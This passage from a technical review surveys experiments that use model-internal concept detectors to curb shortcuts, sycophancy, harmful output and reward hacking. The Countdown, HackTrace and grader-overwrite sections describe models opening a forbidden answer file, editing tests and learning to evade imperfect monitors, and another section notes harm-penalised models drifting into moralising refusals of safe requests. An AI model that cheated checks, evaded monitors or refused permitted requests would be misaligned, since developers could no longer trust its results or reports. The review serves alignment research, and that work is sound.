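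To identify the feature to ignore, the researchers used 128 extra pictures showing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds, labelled by background but not by bird. They subtracted the average activations for one background from those for the other, which gave the background direction because nothing else differed between the two groups. They recomputed this direction every 100 training steps because the network kept changing. The method therefore still needs some examples in which the shortcut doesn't appear with its usual class, but it needs only a few and doesn't need their class labels.

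The penalties' advantage over projection depended on where the researchers intervened. When they froze the image model and trained only the readout, all seven penalties exceeded 94% accuracy and projection did about as well, though the original detector could still read the background only when a penalty was used. When they trained the whole network and applied the penalty at an intermediate layer, accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 93.8%, and the penalties beat projection and two related erasure methods.

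An independent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), tested a projection method, a gradient penalty and three other corrections on small image datasets. Methods based on explanations of the model, including projection and the penalty, generally did better than the standard alternatives. The most consistent of them was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited copies of the training images. The study kept the shortcut strong in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings such as λ, and this choice became unreliable when the data contained very few mismatched examples. Fel and colleagues had an easier task because their validation set showed every bird on both backgrounds.

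The same approach can also encourage a model to rely on a concept, and can limit that reliance to a chosen context. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise golf balls by the tee when one is visible and by the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%. A sparse autoencoder supplied both the context and the features, so nobody had to mark them in the pictures.

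### Which direction to penalise

In the bird experiment, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means as the direction and about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced pictures. Only the direction changed, and both results used a frozen image model and the gradient-times-input penalty.

As with projection in the flattery example, the direction that detects the concept better is the worse one to penalise. Training a probe favours directions in which activations vary little for other reasons, even if the concept shifts activations only slightly along them, whereas the model's readout can use the whole shift. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise warns that a gradient penalty needs an accurate direction.

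In the six invented answers, flattery moves the activation by 2 along v, the difference of means, but only about 1.41 along the probe's direction scaled to length one. The probe's score has a squared correlation of 1 with flattery, compared with 0.6 for the score along v. But the activations vary more along v, with a variance of 1.67 compared with 0.5 along the probe's direction. Multiplying the squared correlation by the variance gives 1 for v and 0.5 for the probe. Fel and colleagues prove that the difference of means always maximises this product.

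They then weighted the variance differently, choosing directions that maximise

R² · V^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation with the concept and V is the variance. At γ = 0 this gives the best linear detector, and at γ = 1 the difference of means. As γ grows, the direction turns toward whatever makes the activations vary most, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept. On the birds, worst-group accuracy was only 61–63% at γ = 0, levelled off at its highest values between 1 and 2, and then declined. The difference of means is thus one of several directions that work about equally well, and has the advantage of needing no search.

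This rule assumes that the two sets of examples used to find the direction differ only in the concept, or at least that their other differences average out. If the flattering examples were also longer, the difference of means would include length, and the penalty would also discourage the model from using length.

### Chest X-rays and drains

The task in the X-ray experiment was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues selected 1,152 training images in which every patient had either both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither. They froze a medical image model and trained a linear readout on top. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on balanced data. A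 penalty along a direction computed from labelled drains, rather than supplied directly, closed most of that gap.

To find the shortcut without naming it in advance, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the image model's activations and kept the 120 features that best distinguished the two classes.
2. For each feature, an AI agent looked at the five X-rays that activated it most strongly and scored how likely it was to be a shortcut.
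3. The researchers used the highest-scoring features to sort 600 X-rays by how strongly they showed the suspected shortcut.
4. They computed the difference of means between the two ends of this ranking, plus seven further directions in which matched pairs of images differed.

One version of the agent received instructions to look for tubes and drains. Another received only a general description of shortcuts, and it identified drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. With either version, several penalties matched or exceeded the readout trained on balanced data.

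The agent saw no drain labels, but the experiment still depended on them. The researchers chose the 600 X-rays to include equal numbers with and without drains in each class. They also used drain labels in the validation set to choose the penalty's settings and the number of directions. Neither step would be possible in a hospital where nobody suspected that the model might rely on drains.

The test set also has only 25 patients in each of the four groups, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points, and an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about ten points. The rise from 33.3% is large enough to be credible, but a lead of a few points over balanced training is not strong evidence that the agent's directions are better. Even balanced training was barely above chance in its worst group.

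### Sycophancy in preference training

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model can become more sycophantic from training data that show almost no sign of sycophancy, whereas shortcuts in images are visible to someone who knows where to look. They asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer, for example by asking whether the model was sure. They measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 challenges. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, this rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards.

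The likely cause is which models wrote the training pairs. In about half of them, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and the large model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, reduced it to 0.6%. Only 11 examples in the dataset contain a user's factual correction, and none shows the model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that best matched the change in the model's activations did not reduce sycophancy.

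Fel and colleagues repeated the search with an AI judge, which flagged under 1% of the data as sycophantic and flagged rejected answers more often than preferred ones. Using their own direction to remove 30,000 pairs lowered sycophancy only slightly. They then applied the gradient-times-input penalty to the preference margin, the amount by which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while the average score on six benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. The result held for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, with λ between 0.1 and 1.

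Filtering, inoculation prompting and subtracting a concept score from the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy and useful learning together. Preventative steering did better than these but worse than the penalty. The shuffle and noise attributions also failed. Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need individual examples that show the behaviour, whereas gradient times input and preventative steering change the direction of the weight updates. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and a developer could not have known in advance which attribution would work.

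It is also unclear exactly what the penalised direction represents. Adding or subtracting the researchers' best version of it moved the share of changed answers between 0% and 90%, so it does affect the behaviour. But when they had an AI model describe the text that activated it most, the descriptions were mostly about formatting and the beginnings and ends of passages. Only the descriptions for the first eight layers mentioned stance or agreement.

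The sycophancy measure would also give a perfect score to a model that never accepted correction, because every question starts from a correct answer. The benchmarks show that the model kept its general ability, but a separate test would be needed to check whether it still changes its answer when the user is right.

Keeping sycophancy at its earlier level also does not remove it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at every training stage of three open model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, Perez measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how often it flatters the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the percentages for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model.

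| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Perez | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

DPO added between two and four points to levels that were already high. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. These results are compatible with the jump from 12% to 32% because the tests differ in their questions, challenges and scoring. A penalty that works perfectly during DPO could still leave most of the sycophancy measured on these benchmarks in place, because the model learned it earlier, in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

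### Removing biases from reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model can pick up a bias from the reward model that scores its answers. Removing the bias from the reward model protects every model trained on its scores. Several groups have tried this with projection or related methods.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited the activations of five trained reward models without retraining them. They computed the difference between the mean last-layer activations for two sets of answers, such as long and short correct ones, and projected it out before the model computed its score. This reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and, in three models, the position of an answer in a list. In the worst case, average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

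But the projection could also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Projecting out the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which was better calibrated at the start. A weaker projection avoided this drop.

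The reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24–63% of cases where they would otherwise have picked the right answer. Projecting out an agreement direction could not reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in these models.

Two differences from the OLMo experiment may explain the contrasting results. Fel and colleagues applied their penalty during training, so the other weights could adapt, and they did not measure whether the model still accepted correct suggestions. Training a model with the penalty and then testing it on both correct and incorrect suggestions would show which difference matters.

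*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find ten features that respond to formatting and set them to zero in six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of a benchmark in which style and correctness conflict. The strongest formatting features were mostly in layers 1 to 3, so superficial biases may be easier to isolate than a concept like agreement.

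*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model to separate features that should affect the score from features that should not, which made the reward almost constant across answers of different lengths. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method reduced the influence of sycophantic phrases that the researchers had planted in part of the training data. Planted phrases are an easier target than sycophancy that arises naturally. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how the data are generated, a method can recover the features that should affect the score even without labels for the unwanted ones.

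### Unnamed concepts and larger models

A reliance penalty constrains only the directions a developer gives it. In the bird and sycophancy experiments, the researchers knew the concept beforehand and could collect examples with and without it. The X-ray agent relaxed this requirement, but it could find a shortcut only if the sparse autoencoder represented it as a separate feature, that feature was among the 120 most closely associated with the diagnosis, and a few pictures were enough to recognise it. A shortcut spread thinly over many features could fail all three conditions. In a fair test, researchers would plant several shortcuts without telling the people running the method, and would provide no balanced validation data.

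The three experiments applied the penalty to pretrained image models or during one stage of preference training. None trained a model from scratch, so it is unknown how the penalty would affect a model that is still forming its concepts. Fel and colleagues leave longer training for future work, and note that pressure on a concept can have effects that appear only over time. The largest model they penalised has 32 billion weights, and DPO had raised its sycophancy less than that of the smaller models, which made the benefit harder to measure. It is also unknown whether the penalty works as well on the largest commercial models, where preference data come from many sources and training runs much longer.

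## Experiments that use a concept detector as the reward

Reliance penalties do not cover rules about a model's outputs, such as a ban on writing harmful instructions, inventing facts or opening a file that the instructions forbid. A detector that reads these concepts from the model's activations can score each output during training. Developers can use the score as the whole reward, a deduction from a task reward, or a loss.

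### From a score to a gradient

Suppose a language model writes an answer y to a prompt x. At each token t, a detector such as a probe or a difference of means turns an activation into a score q_t, which is high when the unwanted concept is present. Fel and colleagues combine the scores into one cost for the whole answer,

C(x, y) = Σ γ^(t−1) · ρ(q_t),

where the sum runs over the tokens, ρ turns a score into a cost of zero or more, and γ, which is at most 1, gives later tokens less weight. The violation ω is the average of C over prompts and over the answers that the model gives to them.

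The reward for an answer is −C if the cost C is used alone, and r − λC if it is deducted from the task reward r. In both cases, reinforcement learning treats C as a fixed number for each answer. If the cost is used as a loss instead, backpropagation also computes how C itself would change with the weights.

For one prompt, ω is the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x) · C(x, y), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The weights affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

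∇ω = E[ C(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇C(x, y) ].

The sampling term, E[C · ∇log π], changes which answers the model gives by making answers with high C less likely. The score term, E[∇C], changes the activations so that the same answer has a lower C.

If a model flatters in half of its answers, and a flattering answer scores 2 and a plain one scores 0, then ω = 1. The sampling term can reduce ω to 0.2 by cutting the share of flattering answers to 10%. The score term can also reduce ω to 0.2 by lowering the score of a flattering answer to 0.4, but the model then still flatters in half of its answers.

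Rewards and deductions keep only the sampling term, but developers must also choose which model's activations the detector reads. If it reads the model in training, the score of a given text can change as the weights change, although no gradient pushes it directly. If it reads a frozen copy of the starting model, the score of a given text is fixed, so the model can improve its score only by writing different text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, instead backpropagated through the detector into the model in training. Their loss differentiates only the scores of answers already sampled, so it keeps only the score term, although Fel and colleagues class the method as keeping both terms. Training this way still changes the text the model writes,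 because the same weights produce both the activations and the next token.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested two ways of training a small pretrained model with a toxicity probe, both using toxic internet comments. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each comment, the probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier picked the replies. In the second, the model was trained on the comments themselves, with the probe's score added to the loss as a penalty. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. Each figure comes from one run and 100 prompts, so its standard error is three to five points. The fall to 14% is probably real, but the penalty's three-point benefit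 could easily be noise.

### Rewarding the correction of false claims

Reinforcement learning needs many scores, and some behaviours are expensive to score. To check a claim about a historical figure, someone has to look it up. Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-weight chat model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of claims by web search, then trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations to reproduce its judgements:

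1. A localisation probe marks the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. A correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction fixes the claim.
4. A retraction probe estimates whether a proposed retraction properly withdraws it.

When the classification probe flagged a claim, the model saw it again in a separate conversation and chose to maintain, retract or correct it. The reward for a correction or retraction was the matching probe's score, multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic. Retracting is easier than correcting, so the researchers constrained the two to a ratio of 40 to 60. They estimate that the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

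The complete system, which runs probes while the model answers and chooses among 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model on held-out questions. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the answer was still in progress, so that later sentences did not build on the error. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

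A developer who deployed only the trained weights would therefore get a 10% reduction. Much of the rest of the reduction does not depend on the training. According to Goodfire's article on *Features as Rewards*, the effect of inserted corrections on later text gave the untrained model a reduction of about 25%. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

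The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not improved by saying less. Its MMLU score fell by two points, and nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Gemini, with the same tools and prompts, both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so a systematic error in its judgements would count as an improvement, though the researchers also audited the labels by hand.

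### An answer file that the model must not open

Fel and colleagues subtracted a detector score from the reward in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, read the numbers from a file and saw an interval containing the target. A second file held the target, and the model was instructed not to read that file. A solution on the n-th attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so solving on the first attempt earned 1, and failure earned 0.

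Training compared 32 runs at a time and favoured those that earned more than the group's average. For each run, the researchers took the highest detector score M at any token and expressed it relative to the group:

s = (M − group mean) / group standard deviation.

They then subtracted λs from the reward, with λ at most 0.4. If two runs both solve the puzzle immediately, but one opens the forbidden file and has s = 1 while the other has s = −1, they receive 0.6 and 1.4 at λ = 0.4, so training favours the run that left the file closed. The researchers reduced λ whenever the rewards within a group varied less than at the start, so the deduction vanishes if every run receives the same reward. The deduction therefore has to work before every run peeks.

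Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Deducting a score along a random direction made no difference. Using a cheating direction instead suppressed opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96–0.98. This held for every version, including those that took the score from the model in training, with or without a gradient through the score, and those that took it from a separate frozen model. Each result averages three runs.

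"Honest" here means only that the model solved the puzzle without opening the file. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so a model could learn to find it from this pattern alone. The penalty does not discourage that shortcut, which may partly explain high rates of honest solving.

Excluding the runs that opened the file from each update worked in one of three seeds. *Steering RL Training*, a study of a model that could overwrite the tests for its own code, suggests why filtering can fail. Even with a filter that identified every successful cheat, the model cheated 0.9% of the time after training, against about 0% with a penalty. The filter kept correct solutions that also tried to overwrite the tests, so training kept making such attempts more common. A penalty makes cheating less likely, whereas a filter only prevents it from being rewarded.

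The researchers then gave the Countdown models 512 chess puzzles without further training, again with a forbidden file containing the answer. The original model opened the file in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, the model opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. Models trained on Countdown with a detector penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48–60% honestly when the detector scores came from the model in training, and 71% when the scores came from the frozen model. The effect of the penalty therefore carried over to a new task, but one that offered the same way to cheat. Whether it would also reduce other kinds of cheating, such as rewriting a test, is untested.

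### Harmful and dishonest answers

In Countdown, the task reward still defined success. Libon and colleagues gave their models no reward for good answers at all. They used two chat models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the refusal direction, and Mistral 7B, whose makers never trained it to refuse. The training loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + q),

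where q is the probe's score, positive for harmful text. A second loss, on ordinary instructions, penalised departures from the original model's answers.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but the models' average StrongREJECT score on harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuing to fit the probe after each update, using the same labelled examples but the current activations, substantially reduced harmful answers.

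A harmful token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3. If training shifts all activations so that every score falls by 3, the token's loss becomes zero, and the answer can stay as harmful as before. Refitting the probe to the shifted activations moves its threshold back between the harmful and harmless examples, so the token's loss rises again. Unless training makes the two groups indistinguishable, the model then has to produce text that resembles the harmless examples to reduce the loss.

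For honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer. With 16 probes per layer, it reached 0.70 using nonlinear probes and 0.75 using linear ones, with little or no loss of general ability. The trained model's answers remained coherent. In one example, it disputed a false premise that the original model had accepted.

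After harmlessness training, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They more often changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text, especially Mistral. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A loss that only penalizes harmful text doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with the same data, but used the score as a reward. They took a difference-of-means direction from a frozen copy of the original model, gave each token credit for the harm that followed it, and trained on the sampling term alone. For each method, they considered only versions of the model that kept 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and chose the one with the lowest score on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The table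 shows StrongREJECT scores on JailbreakBench and ClearHarm, and the share of safe prompts answered. The harmful requests in ClearHarm and the safe prompts in the last column were not used to choose the models.

| Model and training | JailbreakBench | ClearHarm | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 0.73 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, loss through updated probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
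| Mistral, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 0.72 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, loss through updated probe | 0.19 | 0.30 | 90% | 86% |
| Llama, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 86% | 81% |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused more safe requests. Mistral ended exactly at the 80% limit and refused a third of the other safe prompts. A developer who required 90% might have had to accept more harmful answers. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score as harmless.

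The comparison also favours the reward because Fel and colleagues varied three of its settings (its strength, the number of samples per prompt and the discount γ) but only the strength of the competing loss, which gave the reward more chances to produce a good version. They ran each setting only once. The gap between 0.01 and 0.16 is still large, and it appeared in both models.

The success of a frozen copy is consistent with the failure of frozen probes in the earlier experiment because the two experiments froze different things. Libon and colleagues fixed the probe's weights, but the probe still read the activations of the model in training, which could change. Fel and colleagues froze the whole model that did the scoring, so changes in the activations of the model in training could not change the score of a given text. Updating the direction on the model in training worked about as well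 as freezing the copy, as long as the score was still used as a reward. How accurate the original detector remains after either kind of training is a separate question, and part of a dispute over whether developers should train on such signals at all.

### How large the penalty has to be

To discourage cheating, a deduction from the reward must outweigh what the model gains by cheating. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HackTrace* with Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns to write a program that passed its tests. Its instructions said to make the tests pass by any means necessary, and in the main setting it could edit the tests. A passing solution earned 1 and a failing one 0, and the researchers subtracted λ times a detector score between 0 and 1. The table shows results for one set of training conditions. Its second column gives the reward for a cheat that passes with the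 maximum detector score.

| λ | Reward for a fully detected cheat | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passing solutions per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1 |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4 |

At λ = 0.5, a cheat that the detector identifies with certainty still gets more reward than an honest failure. At λ = 1 the two get the same reward, so any uncertainty in the detector makes cheating more rewarding. Under slightly different conditions, λ = 2 reduced cheating from 85.1% to 2.4%. Longer training at λ = 1 reduced it to zero, but λ = 0.5 never worked well. Honest solutions are not always correct. At the larger penalties, only 16–17 of every 100 attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3–6 without a penalty.

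Detector errors change this calculation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could overwrite. Working code earned 3.5 points and failing code that compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. A model that solves 35% of the problems honestly earns 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55, minus 0.1 × 3 for false alarms, which leaves 1.25 and makes honesty the better strategy. At 70% accuracy, cheating is better, earning 1.4 against 0.65 for honesty.

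This assumes that the detector's errors are random. The researchers simulated random errors by flipping correct labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these artificial detectors suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and AI judges whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Real detectors' errors follow a pattern that training can find. With ordinary probes or AI judges, most of the ten runs still ended in cheating.

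Small or rare penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and worth twice as much as a correct answer, 40% of the runs ended up producing only wrong answers. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) notes that in an earlier set of experiments, cheating and evasion were common when training only weakly limited how far the model could move from its starting point, and honesty appeared only when both this limit and the detector penalty were stronger.

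Easier problems also helped. Without monitoring, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, but only 60% of those on an easier set did, probably because honest attempts earned more reward. Wong and colleagues combined easier problems, a more sensitive detector and either a stronger judge or, for probes, filtering instead of a penalty. They tested this on a medical task in which the grader gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved probe method cut this sycophancy by about 22 percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers by about one point. The ordinary probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy.

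*Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of the same programming loophole, found that a probe penalty prevented cheating in all three of its runs. Its runs were fewer and shorter than those of Wong and colleagues, and its probe was trained on examples of the loophole that the model could exploit. Wong and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on other data, but when they used examples of the same loophole, their probe also suppressed cheating. The earlier success therefore probably depended on knowing the cheat in advance, and a developer facing a new training task may not know it.

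### When the output already shows the cheating

A detector that reads a model's internals is most useful when no external check can do the same job. In a small test on arithmetic problems, the grader accepted one incorrect value, which the prompt displayed as a hint. Within about five training steps, a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to copy the hint. A probe identified the copied answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint identified all of them. When the grader also required written steps, the model did the calculations honestly instead of learning to fake the steps, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The test used one model and single training runs, so it does not show that disguised cheating never arises.

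Jiang and colleagues found something similar with more realistic programs. A simple classifier using features of the finished files, such as how the tests had changed, had an average AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the best detector that read only the activations computed while the model was writing. Combining file features with activations raised the AUROC to 0.997. When the file classifier alone was used as a training penalty with λ = 10, it held cheating to 1.2% after 240 steps. A classifier based on word frequencies failed because the model learned to cheat in code with few comments, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. Output checks can therefore work well if they examine what the code does to the tests rather than its wording.

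The same question applies to Countdown, where the record of a run shows whether the model opened the forbidden file. Fel and colleagues compared their penalty with filtering, but not with a plain deduction for opening the file. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on the true labels reduced cheating to about zero, so a plain deduction might have worked equally well in Countdown. A possible advantage of the internal score is that nobody had to anticipate this file, because one version of the cheating direction came from unrelated software tasks.

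False claims are harder to check from the text, and the evidence on them is mixed. When Prasad and colleagues chose among 256 candidate corrections, using probes led to a successful correction nearly 15 percentage points more often than using the same model's written ratings. Wong and colleagues found the opposite with biographies, where a reward that favoured detail led the model to invent facts. Their best method with a large AI judge, which read only the text, reduced the invention by 86 percentage points, while their best method with a probe reduced it by 9. The probe recognised 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent them.

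## Experiments that choose training data by the concepts it teaches

A developer can also change the training data instead of the loss or the reward. The hard part is deciding which examples to change, and several groups have used a model's internal concepts to choose them.

### Scoring examples along a concept direction

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had carried slightly more weight, without training the model again. The usual version asks about the loss on one test answer, and the examples it ranks highest often share that answer's wording rather than its meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ask about a concept's activation instead. Let a(q) be the activation on a test prompt q, v the concept direction and L(z) the loss on a training example z. The influence of z on the concept is

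I(z) = −∇(v·a(q)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Both gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse shrinks weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. A positive value means that giving z more weight in the training loss would strengthen the concept.

This calculation is slow, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it. If H is replaced by the identity matrix, and the way the weights link the two activations is ignored, what remains is the push that the example gives the activation along v. The distance between the example's answer y and the answer y′ that the model would give to the same prompt x approximates that push:

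v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

This score, the projection difference, comes from the earlier work on persona vectors. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, v·a(x, y).

Suppose a flattering training answer is at (3, 1) in the invented two-number layer, where v = (1, 0). If the model's own answer is plain, at (1, 1), the projection difference is 2. If the model already flatters, at (3, 1), the difference is 0, because training on the example would add no flattery. The vector filter gives 3 in both cases and is much faster, based on the times for 1,000 examples.

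| Method | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s | Reading each example |
| Projection difference | 142 s | Writing the model's own answer as well |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | Gradients over the weights |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 s | Gradients over the weights |

The last two times leave out the computation of H⁻¹, which is itself expensive for a large model.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on models with 7 and 8 billion weights and four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained, and had an AI judge score how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The vector filter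 did well when the faulty examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, which contains nothing that looks evil. A few examples could have much more effect than the rest. Training on all the insecure-code data gave a score near 1, while training on a small top-ranked part gave one about ten times higher.

Their more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This is a useful result from much less training data, but it was the best of many settings, and the evil score was only 1.5 points lower on a 100-point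 scale.

### Filtering tokens before pretraining

All these scores need a model that already represents the concept, and in pretraining there is no such model yet. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore took their labels from a different model, the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. They wanted to train a model that knew biology but no medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a model without dangerous knowledge. Language models described the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token.

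Running a 9-billion-weight model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on 8.2 million labelled tokens to identify medical ones. The probe reads the activations of two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left, because whether "virus" is medical can depend on the words after it. In one method they ignored the loss on medical tokens, and in another they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

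The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the model filtered with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Such an unfiltered model would have about 22 million weights, because the compute needed for efficient training grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, though 1.8 billion weights is still small.

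The gap was also harder to reverse than unlearning. Rathi and Radford attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to match it as a model treated with RMU, a leading method for scrambling knowledge after pretraining.

After the same refusal training, the placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Filtering therefore did not leave it unable to recognise what it should refuse, which is also a risk of training away the representation of harm. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

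The extra compute that filtering needs depends mostly on the classifier. Counting compute as weights times training tokens, training the classifier's two 224-million-weight models took about an eighth as much as training the largest filtered model, and the classifier must then read the whole corpus once. That fraction would be smaller for a larger model using the same classifier. The classifier's accuracy matters more than its compute, because when few labels were wrong, randomly flipping even a few more made filtering much less effective. Another limitation is that the classifier recognises text about medicine, which may not be the text that makes a model good at medicine.

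### Describing a preference dataset before training

Both approaches start from a concept that somebody has named. Bhalla and colleagues try to find the concepts first, using Dolci, the preference dataset behind the OLMo 3 chat models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features reads both answers in each of 259,842 pairs.
2. Features that tend to appear together form 814 clusters, each roughly one concept.
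3. The pairs are sorted into 512 topics according to the concepts in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred.
4. For each topic and concept, a score records how much more often the concept's features appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. The average score outside the topic is subtracted from the average inside it.
5. Only effects with the same sign in two separate halves of the data remain.

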